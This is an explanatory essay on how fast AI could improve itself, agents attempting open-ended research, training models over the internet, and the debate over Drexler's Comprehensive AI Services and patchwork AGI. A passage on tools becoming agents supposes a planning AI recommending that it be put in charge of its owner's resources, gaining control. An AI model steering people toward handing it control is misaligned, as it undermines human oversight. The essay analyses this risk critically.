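A speedup can fade, because each discovery may make the next one harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. In their model, this happens if

r × e × c > 1

Here r is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. An algorithm is better if it reaches the same capability with less computing. e is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and c converts algorithmic improvement into points on that index.

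They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research resources have both roughly tripled each year. They set c at 6.5, based on the historical relation between training compute and index scores. So e has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

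The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, when the company's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025. If each point contributed equally, it raised productivity by about 9% (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably lower.

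A loop below the threshold can still make progress much faster. With the 9% figure, r × e × c is about 0.56. If the laboratory hired more researchers, the direct improvement in its algorithms would lead to a second improvement 56% as large, then a third 56% as large as the second, and so on. The total would approach 2.3 times the direct effect, but progress would still depend on somebody adding people or chips.

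The conclusion also depends on r. In one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues review, algorithms improve tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. If research inputs only tripled each year, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7%, below the 9% figure. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, r is lower and the threshold is higher. Outsiders can't settle this because the laboratories don't publish how they divide their research spending.

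The paper calls its estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation and expects e to rise, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. METR (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, says that an extended and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out. I.J. Good proposed in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people would design still better machines, and he thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In this model, an explosion might not follow even if AI did all of the research.

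### Research that no program can score

Agents may make quick gains at first and then run out of easy ones. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and note that several researchers think AI has so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster, and that each further 1% had taken people about 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 to spend. The models made only small contributions, even though a program could score every attempt.

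Much AI research has no such score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables no longer resembles what a model expects. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and chips for experiments. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

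They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments without help. Nearly all the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable and resembled the human researchers' early approaches.

The agents lacked judgement about what to do next. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tested six approaches on small or artificial datasets, rejected all of them within 14 hours, and then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of method it had looked for could not work. It had about 110 hours left. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

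AI reviewers had already given the agents many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, and the agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. If AI reviewers can recognise good research more reliably than agents can produce it, a laboratory could use their verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

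Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced most of the same failures. The researchers could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research, and laboratories have released stronger systems since. A laboratory might also be able to improve its models a great deal by optimising what it can measure, while leaving the open-ended questions to its human staff.

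### The need for real problems

Reed doubts that general superintelligence would follow quickly even if agents became excellent AI researchers. He argues that getting good at solving problems requires a source of problems, and that the only source is slow contact with the real world. Models in an isolated laboratory would keep scoring higher on its tests without getting much better at anything outside it. He calls this a Goodhart Singularity, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

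He finds support in how laboratories now add skills. Mechanize, which builds training exercises, describes an engineer spending a week on each one to fix a single failure in a leading model. He thinks this wouldn't be necessary if skills transferred easily. He also doesn't think more efficient learning could make up for the lack of records of people doing most jobs.

Reed makes an exception for coding, because programs are text and programmers have left a great deal of it online. Mathematics is similar. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so a laboratory can generate as much practice as it can pay for. DeepMind's AlphaProof learned this way in 2024, by attempting millions of problems and training on the proofs the checker accepted. Many of those problems were translations of ones people had written, so the system depended on an outside source of problems, but it didn't need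 to be deployed to get them.

AI research is partly like this, because a training run produces a real result and the laboratory creates new research problems every time it builds a model. Reed's argument therefore gives little reason to think that the internal loop will stall at improving AI, but much more reason to doubt that better AI research will lead to competence at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues' model allows for this gap by separating "narrow" capabilities, which speed up the search for better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities can accelerate without broad ones because only the narrow ones feed back into research.

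No program can grade work such as negotiating a contract or running a company within minutes, and the agents' poor choices in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that judgement does not come automatically with technical skill. But Reed is arguing about superintelligence, and general capability is a lower standard. A well-educated adult can start most office jobs badly and become competent within months. A model could do the same without having practised those jobs, if it learned quickly on the job. Claude Fable 5.2's results with a simulated robot also suggest that skills transfer more than Reed expected in May, if Anthropic is right that the model had not been trained for those tasks.

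Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built for narrow research might discover how to learn from very little experience and update its weights while in use. Reed replies that a laboratory couldn't tell which learning method was best without trying them on varied real problems. That seems too pessimistic, because a laboratory could remove a programming language, a branch of science or a family of games from the training data and measure how fast each method learned it. This test would favour methods suited to well-documented subjects, which might do worse at sales or management, but it would probably be enough to find a much better learner than today's.

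That learner would still have to acquire the knowledge that exists only in particular workplaces. Dwarkesh Patel expects this knowledge to come from copies deployed throughout the economy. Reed mentions an alternative in which a laboratory builds its own factories and hires workers to wear cameras and motion sensors on the job. The laboratory would then own all the experience and wouldn't have to persuade customers to share theirs. But it would have to pay for the factories and could learn no faster than the work got done.

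## One model trained across the internet

A group that cannot afford a frontier data centre might still train a large model by pooling other people's computers over the internet. This would change who can build general AI, but it would not give the model any new experience, because the groups that have tried it mostly used the same kind of web text as everyone else. The case therefore tests only whether training has to happen in one place.

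*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes a large company spreading a training run across its own data centres from a community training a model over the internet. Both approaches need to exchange less data than ordinary training does, but only community training would weaken large companies' control over frontier AI.

### Training with fewer exchanges

Ordinary training over a slow connection leaves the chips idle most of the time, because they have to exchange corrections after every step. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, found that sites can do this far less often. Each site starts with a full copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps, perhaps several hundred. The sites then compare results. If θ stands for the weights they all started with, and θ₁ to θ_M for the weights that the M sites ended with, the average change is

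Δ = θ − (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_M) / M

DiLoCo passes Δ to a second algorithm, the outer optimiser, which treats it as one large correction to θ. Subtracting Δ from θ would only average the sites' models, but the outer optimiser also adds part of the changes from earlier rounds, so the model moves further in directions that the sites' updates share round after round. Every site then starts the next round from the new weights.

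With eight sites, this worked as well as ordinary training and needed 500 times less communication. Later results were less favourable. The sites' copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, and this does more harm when there are more sites. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), going from one site to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times the compute of a central run to reach the same quality, though this extrapolates far beyond eight sites.

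### What the savings amount to

A model with 72 billion parameters takes up 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending that much over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 3.2 hours. The table extends this to a run of 150,000 steps, counting only one site's upload time.

| Method | Data per exchange | Time per exchange | Total upload time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exchange after every step | 144 GB | 3.2 hours | 55 years |
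| Full exchange every 30 steps | 144 GB | 3.2 hours | 22 months |
| Compressed exchange every 30 steps | 2 GB | 2.6 minutes | 9 days |

The last row uses the settings of Covenant-72B, a model trained over the internet (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Each site sends only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, using two bits for the size of each change and 12 for its position. This totals about 2 gigabytes each round. The site keeps a running total of what it left out and adds most of it to the next round, so a small change that persists is eventually sent.

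Lidin and colleagues report that sites took 70 seconds on average to exchange updates after every 20 minutes of training, which kept the chips busy 94.5% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the connection speeds they give. At 110 megabits per second, uploading 2 gigabytes takes 143 seconds, and downloading the updates of 19 other sites at 500 megabits per second takes about ten minutes. The real connections were probably faster, but even at the stated speeds the chips would have been busy up to two-thirds of the time, which is enough to train a model.

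### The largest runs

The next table compares the main internet runs with Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre. Compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on which guessing scores about 25%. Lidin and colleagues measured the scores in the table.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Compute (operations) | Participants | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
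| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 approved sites | 32.7% |
| Consilience (first run) | 2025 | 40 billion | 3 × 10^23 | Approved sites | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 5 × 10^23 | Open to anyone, about 17 sites at a time | 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 3 × 10^22 | Open to anyone, 330 computers in all | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 70 billion | 8 × 10^23 | One company | 65.6% |

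Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 showed that DiLoCo worked outside a research laboratory, but the model was weak. Epoch AI estimates that the model would score about 98 on its Capabilities Index, similar to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a smaller model from around the same time that used a similar amount of compute.

Covenant-72B is much better. It roughly matched Llama 2 70B, then almost three years old, with less compute. But it also benefited from newer training data, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much efficiency is lost by training over the internet. It used about one and a half times as much compute as GPT-3 and less than 1/800 as much as Grok 3.

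Because anyone with the hardware could join, the organisers needed a way to reject useless or dishonest work. A validator program measured how well the model predicted a small sample of text before and after applying a participant's update. It also checked whether the update helped more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text, a test that anyone who had copied somebody else's work would fail. At least 70 participants contributed over the run. Each needed eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which ruled out home computers.

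Pluralis-8B came closer to including them. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) divided the model's layers into seven stages, so that each participant held only one stage and could use an ordinary graphics card. They compressed the signals passing between stages about a hundredfold. Over 40 days, computers joined the run 669 times and left it 607 times without stopping it. The model was nearly as good as one trained centrally for comparison, but the run processed only 63% as many tokens for the same computing power.

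Covenant AI described its run as the largest of its kind, but 0G Labs (2026) claims in a press release to have trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025. The company also promised to train the model again in public and release the weights. A larger model does not necessarily mean a larger run, since compute also depends on the amount of training text.

Reinforcement learning may be easier to distribute than pretraining. Copies of the model can attempt problems separately, and the learner only has to collect the attempts and occasionally send out new weights. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 computers to generate attempts for a model with 32 billion parameters. According to Epoch AI, generating them took four times as much compute as the training. The copies could be a few versions behind the learner, so the chips didn't have to wait for each update. If laboratories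 keep getting more of their progress from reinforcement learning, a growing share of the work will suit scattered computers. But Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 centrally, which suggests that even a company committed to distributed training found this more practical.

### Leaving the data where it is

DiLoCo is a variant of federated learning, a method for training a model on data that stays with its owners. Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google proposed federated learning in 2016, with phones as the main example. A server sends the current model to a sample of phones. Each phone trains it on its own data, such as what the owner has typed, and returns only the updated weights. The server then averages the results, giving more influence to phones with more data, and sends the new model out for another round.

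Car and robot fleets could do the same, but those in this comparison send data to a central learner. One likely reason is that an update is useful only to the version of the model that produced it, whereas a company can use a recording of a near miss to train every later model, have people label it, or build a simulation from it. The recording may also be smaller. An update to a model with a billion parameters takes up 2 gigabytes before compression, while a short video clip might take up 100 megabytes. A car's computer also has to run the driving system and is too weak to train a large model. And a company that already has permission to collect the data gains little from leaving it in the car.

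Federated learning is more useful when owners refuse to hand over their data, as a hospital or a bank might. In those cases, distributing the computing could bring in new experience, including some of the workplace records that Reed thinks laboratories lack. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) describes federated learning as a natural starting point for training across institutions, but lists firewalls, incompatible software and unreliable networks as obstacles. Confidentiality is another obstacle, because outsiders can sometimes reconstruct part of the data from an update, so a bank that would not share its records might not share updates either.

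### Physical need or economic advantage

The large companies are starting to spread training across sites. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* attributes this to shortages of power, cooling and space at single locations. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Companies can also buy much faster links. DriveNets (2026), which sells networking equipment, says it connected two data centres 52 miles apart at 111.2 terabits per second. At that speed, sending the 144 gigabytes that would take hours over a home connection would take about a hundredth of a second.

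Looser coupling also helps a company cope with broken chips. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds, and in ordinary training one failure can stop the whole run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) divides a run among eight groups of chips that never wait for one another. In simulations of a cluster that size, the chips did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can continue on the remaining chips after a failure. Models of up to 9 billion parameters trained this way performed about as well as those trained the ordinary way. Nobody has published a comparable test at frontier scale.

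Distance still limits training, and so does the speed at which data moves inside a single building. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data will start to limit runs larger than about 2 × 10^28 operations, or 50 times the number used to train Grok 3. That limit applies to central runs too, though using much larger batches of text per step might raise it.

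The internet groups' more immediate problem is getting enough chips. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that their largest runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest central ones. The compute used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the frontier, and at those rates they would catch up in five and a half years. But much of that growth was possible because the first runs were tiny. Covenant-72B used eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1 about 15 months later, a growth rate of only about fivefold a year. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but if that pace is typical, the gap is not closing.

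In principle, there are plenty of chips. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's analysis held less than 2% of the world's AI computing capacity. Most of the rest belongs to owners who already have uses for it, so an internet project would have to attract or pay them. Epoch AI compares two earlier projects that pooled other people's computers. At its peak speed, Folding@home, whose volunteers lent their computers for medical research, could have completed a training run the size of GPT-4's in about 100 days. Bitcoin, which pays its contributors, has attracted about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI chips would have been enough for a run more than 100 times larger.

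Payment therefore matters at least as much as bandwidth. Covenant AI rewarded participants through a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and gave the finished model away. Pluralis wants to prevent any participant from obtaining all the weights, so that contributors can earn money from the model's use. This could attract more computing power but would make the model less open.

A laboratory that can afford its own data centres has little reason to train over the internet, which is less efficient. The extra cost of an internet run is uncertain, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls for a standard way to compare the two approaches in dollars. The technical results so far suggest that a frontier run needs a great deal of centrally coordinated computing, but that the hardware may not need to be in one place. The advantage of concentrating training in a few companies is therefore mainly economic.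 If power shortages force companies to split up their largest sites, the first frontier model trained across long distances will probably still belong to a single company that owns all the sites involved.

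## Comprehensive AI Services

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), which Drexler proposed in 2019, would divide capability among many systems, so that no single system would need all of it. The internet projects, by contrast, spread the computing for a single model across many owners. The debate over whether general capability would come from one system or many began at least a decade before Drexler's proposal, when no one had yet trained a large language model.

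### The debate of 2008

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, by finding a better design. He pointed out that human and chimpanzee brains share a basic plan, and that evolution had only a few million years to make them different, yet only humans have been to the Moon. If small changes in design can matter that much, an AI that understood its own design might find the next change, become better at finding changes, and continue until no rival could catch up. Nothing had improved itself in this way before. Evolution produced better brains without those brains speeding up evolution, and a neuroscientist cannot rewrite her own brain.

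Hanson replied, citing economic history, that most progress comes from many small innovations in different places, and that people who trade them do better than people who try to make everything themselves. By his estimates, the world economy doubled about once every thousand years in the farming era and about once every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth sped up enormously at the start of each era, but no farming village or factory town took over the world, because others copied or bought what the pioneers had found. He expected AI projects to share parts and knowledge for the same reason, and secretive ones to fall behind. Yudkowsky doubted that AIs could trade like this, since two minds with different designs may be unable to exchange what they have learned.

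Hanson was right about copying, as the spread of scaling laws between laboratories and Kimi K3's short lag behind the closed models show. But he also expected progress to depend on accumulating a large store of knowledge, and he praised Cyc, whose staff had spent decades entering common-sense facts by hand. A general learning method later picked up such facts from text, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. But that method needed vast amounts of data and money, whereas Yudkowsky had thought a small team with a better idea might be enough.

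### AI as a product of research

Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, kept Yudkowsky's loop of self-improvement but, like Hanson, divided the work among many parts. He started from how people make AI systems. Researchers choose a task, assemble components, train the result, test it and release it. He thought most writing about advanced AI had instead treated it as a single mind that learns, acts and improves itself.

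They release services. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defines a service in a summary of Drexler's report as an AI system that delivers a limited result with limited resources in a limited time. A translation program qualifies even if it contains extensive knowledge of history and chemistry, because its job ends when it has translated the sentence.

Any list of services will leave out some tasks, but Drexler counts developing new services as a service too. If the collection can build whatever service it lacks, it is general as a whole, even though none of its members is. The system that builds a new service doesn't have to change itself. In this picture, agents are products that clients can order. A company might commission one agent to run a warehouse and another to negotiate with suppliers, and neither would have a special role in improving AI.

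Drexler applies the same reasoning to an intelligence explosion. If AI will eventually be able to speed up any human task, it will eventually speed up the parts of AI research that people still do. This doesn't require a system that rewrites itself. Searching for better network designs, writing tests and designing chips are loosely connected jobs, and none of them requires competence at everything. A better training method from one group of tools helps another group design better chips, and these gains feed back into the whole field. Drexler sees no obvious limit to how fast this could go.

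The argument is sound, but it shows only that automated research could be spread over many specialised tools. It includes no reason why a laboratory that had one system able to do all of these jobs would prefer a hundred single-purpose ones.

### Learning in one place, acting in many

Drexler's model also includes a fleet, but he separates acting from learning. Although people learn by doing, a capable AI does not have to learn while it works. A brilliant engineer who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve the problem in front of her, and a released AI system can likewise act without learning. A separate development system learns from records of what the released system did and produces the next version.

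A developer can pool experience across copies of a system. N copies gather a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one copy would take, and each bears 1/N of the cost of training. Teaching takes less work too, since a user who corrects one copy has in effect corrected all of them. Drexler also claims that if the developer fixes each new mistake as soon as any copy makes it, the mistake happens only once in the whole fleet, and the chance that it happens to a particular copy is at most 1/N. With 100,000 copies and 5,000 different possible mistakes, each copy would make 0.05 mistakes on average.

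A real fleet would do worse than these figures. N copies gather N times as much experience, but the error rate falls as a power law of experience. With an exponent of 0.3, a fleet of 1,000 copies reaches any given error rate 1,000 times sooner than a single copy, but after a year of work its error rate is only about eight times lower. The limit on mistakes also assumes that each one is repaired instantly. If a repair takes a month, every copy that meets the same situation during that month can make the same mistake, and retraining may bring back old mistakes.

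Drexler expected this combination of pooled experience and centralised learning to dominate the development of advanced agents. His proposal is therefore only partly decentralised, because it spreads capability over many services but has each service learn centrally.

### How the collection would meet a new request

Drexler's worked example is engineering design. A conversational service turns a client's wishes into a rough concept, and a second service turns the concept into a formal specification. The core of the system then repeatedly proposes, simulates and scores designs. A shared library keeps useful results for later jobs, and developers get feedback from experience with the finished products.

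The same arrangement could supply an AI capability that nobody has built yet. Suppose a salmon farm wants its underwater cameras to give warning of sick fish. The system first has to find out whether a suitable service exists. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as points in a space with many dimensions, where similar tasks lie close together. If the vector t stands for the request and vᵢ for the i-th service, one common measure of closeness is

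similarity = (t · vᵢ) / (|t| |vᵢ|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. When Drexler was writing, programs could already search billions of stored items for near matches within milliseconds, so a very long list of services would not be an obstacle.

In this case the closest matches are a program that counts fish and, after that, one that finds skin disease in cattle. Neither will do, so the request goes to a development service. Drexler pictures each service as a tile covering part of the space of tasks, and a development service as a very large tile that responds more slowly and needs more instruction. The farm tells it which diseases matter and how many false alarms the staff would tolerate. The service then takes the fish counter's recognition component, trains several versions on footage labelled by a vet, and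 keeps the one that does best on held-back footage. A testing service looks for failures in that version using murky water and unfamiliar parasites. The farm receives a program that doesn't change in use, and the development service uses its mistakes to improve the next version. When a trout farm asks for something similar a year later, most of the work has already been done.

No part of this chain can do everything, but the development service comes close. It must understand a request about any subject, know enough about fish disease to ask sensible questions, and judge whether a solution is good enough to ship. Building that one service therefore involves much of the difficulty of building general intelligence. Drexler would divide it further, into narrower services that interpret, propose, build and criticise. He and his critics came to disagree mainly about whether the divided version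 could compete with an undivided one.

### Would a single system win?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, agreed that services might replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he expected unified systems to overtake the services afterwards. He argued that it is hard to be sure powerful services are safe, and hard to combine weak ones into something that can compete.

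Ngo doubted that complex work divides cleanly among separate services. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it with almost every paragraph. He could not see how one service would hold that understanding while another did the writing. He also argued that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so a hundred services that all need language and common sense might as well be one system. Whatever combines the services for a new task would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to carry out long plans, so it would start to resemble the general agent that Drexler said was unnecessary.

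A long chain of services also has more points where errors can enter. If a job passes through 20 services that each succeed 98% of the time, and their failures are independent, the job succeeds only 67% of the time. Drexler expects separate services to check and criticise one another. If a checker caught nine in ten failures and each service could try again once, the job's success rate would rise to about 95%. But a checker can only catch failures it can recognise, and a misunderstanding at the start may look reasonable to every later service.

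Shah reached a similar conclusion from the history of machine learning. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained end to end had outperformed systems that engineers had divided into stages. He expected collections of services to arrive first, because they need less computing power, and integrated systems to gradually replace them as data and computing power grew.

Drexler replied to Shah by email that the supposed advantages of a unified agent came from an "illusion of simplicity", because putting every function into one opaque system hides the components without removing the need for any of them. In his report, he had also argued that components can learn more when trained separately. Children chase balls into the road too rarely for a driving system to learn much about it from traffic, but they often chase balls in playgrounds, so a component trained on children's behavior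 there could improve the system's driving. He saw little use in merging the knowledge of an organic chemist with that of a customer relations manager, even if both worked for the same company.

The playground example supports learning from many settings more strongly than it supports separate services, since a single model trained on both roads and playgrounds would have the same advantage. Training requirements also weaken the case for separate services. Suppose 1,000 services each need a grasp of language that takes 100 units of training and a speciality that takes one. Training them separately takes 101,000 units, while training the language component once and sharing it brings the total to 1,100. Drexler allowed for shared components, so this saving is available in his model too. But in this example the shared component accounts for nearly all of the ability, and whoever trains it has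 built something close to a general system.

The choice may be less sharp than the critics suggested. One reader of Shah's summary suggested that separate services could pass their errors back to a common language model to improve it, which would give a range of possibilities between the two. Shah broadly agreed, but thought the shared model would become harder for people to understand as the services came to depend on it. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, worried about a much shorter route, in which somebody connects a planning service and a service that carries out plans to each other and to the internet as soon as both exist. Shah replied that this would not be an AGI in Drexler's sense, because nobody would have trained the assembly to pursue a single long-term goal. That distinction hardly matters for a question about capability, because an assembly that could do most human work would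 be general whatever its goals were.

### Tools and agents

A related question is whether useful AI has to act at all. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea of "tool AI" to a 2011 discussion by Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell. A tool AI would answer questions or suggest plans and leave people to act on them, as a mapping program suggests a route for someone to drive.

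Gwern argued that agents would beat tools for two reasons. An agent doesn't have to wait for approval, so a firm that lets its AI trade or repair servers directly will be faster than one that has a person approve each action. Agents should also become more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run or which line of thought to drop will learn more from the same amount of computation than one that can't.

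CAIS partly addresses the second point. Shah noted that one service can choose training data for another or improve its design, so the collection would get much of the same benefit without any service directing its own development. He still thought removing the boundaries between services would bring large gains. Drexler conceded that people would hand over decisions that must be made quickly, such as those in missile defence and high-frequency trading. But he expected them to keep strategic decisions, because there is usually time to think, and a system that could make an excellent decision could equally well offer people excellent options to choose from. Ngo was not convinced, because if a chief executive can never improve on the AI's advice, the company gains nothing by waiting for her approval.

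*Tools want to become agents* argues that if an owner asks a planning tool for the best way to use all of their resources, the tool may well recommend putting itself in charge of something, because it is one of the most valuable of those resources. The tool would then gain control if the owner followed its advice, even if it had no ambition of its own.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI, was more sympathetic to Drexler in *Book Review Reframing Superintelligence*. He welcomed a new idea in a field he thought had become less interesting since 2014, though he complained that the claims start to sound the same after a while. He read Drexler as asking whether future AI might be like present AI, only better. A superhuman translation program, for example, would still be a translation program, with no reason to develop other goals. That example was natural in 2019, but by 2026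 the same model could produce a good translation and write a company's software.

Customers have since shown that they want agents. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for their book about the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares observe that laboratories are trying to make their models more agentic because it makes business sense and users ask for it. This supports Gwern's economic argument. The evidence for his argument about intelligence is more mixed. Language models got most of their knowledge from text they did not choose, and reinforcement learning, the active stage of training, has become more important only since about 2024.

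### The forecast against the record

The table compares the main claims in Drexler's report with the position in late 2026.

| Claim in 2019 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One system is unlikely to learn very different tasks well | One model translates, writes code, answers medical questions and controls a simulated robot | Wrong |
| Broad ability comes from combining narrow components | Developers usually start with a broad model, adapt it and connect it to tools | Mostly wrong |
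| Customers use AI as services for limited tasks | Providers sell access by subscription or by the amount of use | Right |
| Learning stays separate from acting | Released models keep fixed weights, and providers train the next version separately | Right so far |
| AI automates AI research piece by piece, using many specialised tools | Automation is gradual, but copies of one general model do much of the work | Half right |
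| Self-modifying general agents offer no compelling value | General agents are in demand, but they mostly do tasks that people assign and do not retrain themselves | Partly right |
| A full range of superhuman services comes before superhuman general agents | Neither exists yet | Undecided |

The mistake in the first row led to the one in the second. Drexler wrote that for AI systems "generality is a challenge, not a default". He asked what it would mean to train one system on everything, and what inputs, outputs, design and measure of success could suit conversation, driving and AI research at once. Text prediction turned out to be a good answer for most intellectual work, because the same kind of input, output and measure of success work for any subject. A month after his report came out, OpenAI published GPT-2, an early demonstration of this.

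Drexler came close to the answer with his favourite example of a safe service, translation. He pointed out that a really good translator would need to know psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, and concluded, correctly, that broad knowledge can serve a narrow task. But a system with all that knowledge also needs only a little more training to do many other tasks, and this has mattered more for where general capability comes from.

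Specialisation did survive inside individual models. Drexler cited a 2017 translation network as evidence that intelligent systems divide their labour. The network contained thousands of small "experts", which developed their own specialities during training, and it sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. Many large models now use this design. DeepSeek's V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them for each token. But one training run produces all the experts together, and they depend on the rest of the network, so nobody can take one out and sell it as a service.

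Drexler revisited his report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He thought its abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although the technology was very different from what he had expected. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but he acknowledged that a single language model could provide many different ones. He wrote that this weakened his argument that general systems are needlessly complex, significantly but not decisively. He also thought general agents now looked easier to build, and that people would probably build them even though services had made them less valuable. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier, since developers can fit a broad model to a narrow role with some extra training or a few instructions.

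His verdict on the abstract model is too generous. Almost anything an AI does for somebody counts as a service, including the work of a general agent, so it is hard to imagine a commercial AI industry that would not fit. Ngo had already complained in 2019 that the idea of a service was fuzzy. Drexler also made a more specific prediction that could be tested, that broad ability would be built up from narrower parts, and so far it has been wrong.

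Other parts of Drexler's work may stay relevant longer. In 2023 he was developing the open agency model, in which some AI systems propose plans, others criticise them, people choose between them, and further systems carry out limited pieces of the chosen plan. Copies of a single model can fill all the AI roles if they have different instructions and information. This keeps the division of labour without the need to build hundreds of separate models.

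Services that create new services have also begun to appear. In 2026, a salmon farm could ask a coding agent for a disease detector. The agent would find a vision model, write the training program, run it on the farm's footage and test the result. The detector would be a narrow service of the kind Drexler described, and it might detect disease better and more cheaply than the general model that built it. If such services can fill enough gaps in a general model's abilities, Drexler's mechanism could still supply the last part of general capability. A central training run would have supplied the rest, including the ability to build the detector. To contribute more than that, a group of services would have to solve problems that the best single model cannot, as the patchwork AGI hypothesis proposes.

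## Networks of specialised agents

Drexler's services are a forerunner of patchwork AGI, but he expected developers to fill the gaps in the collection deliberately. Tomašev and colleagues think a network of agents could become general before any of its members does, without anybody planning it, as companies connect agents they built for separate purposes.

Agents can differ in ability even if they run on the same model. One may have access to a company's records, and another may be able to run code. Developers also add scaffolding, the software around a model that controls which steps it follows and when it uses a tool. Scaffolding that suits legal research can make an agent worse at other work, so in practice each agent becomes a specialist.

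In the paper's example, four agents produce a report on a company's finances that none of them could have written alone. Agent A receives the request, divides it up, and has agent B search for market news and the company's official filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, looks for trends in those figures, and agent A combines everything into a summary.

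This is mainly because nobody gave any one agent all the tools. One model with a search engine, a document reader and somewhere to run code could do all four jobs. The example shows how a network can assemble a capability from parts, but it doesn't show that a single agent couldn't have the same capability.

Agents from different companies also need a common way to find and instruct one another. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents pass work to each other. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves. If connecting agents stays expensive, the network will remain sparse, but it could grow very quickly if connections become almost free. Agents might also hire people for narrow or physical jobs. Tomašev and colleagues would still count such a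 network as a weaker kind of patchwork AGI if the agents set the goals and coordinated the work. Their safety proposals centre on keeping these networks inside controlled, monitored markets.

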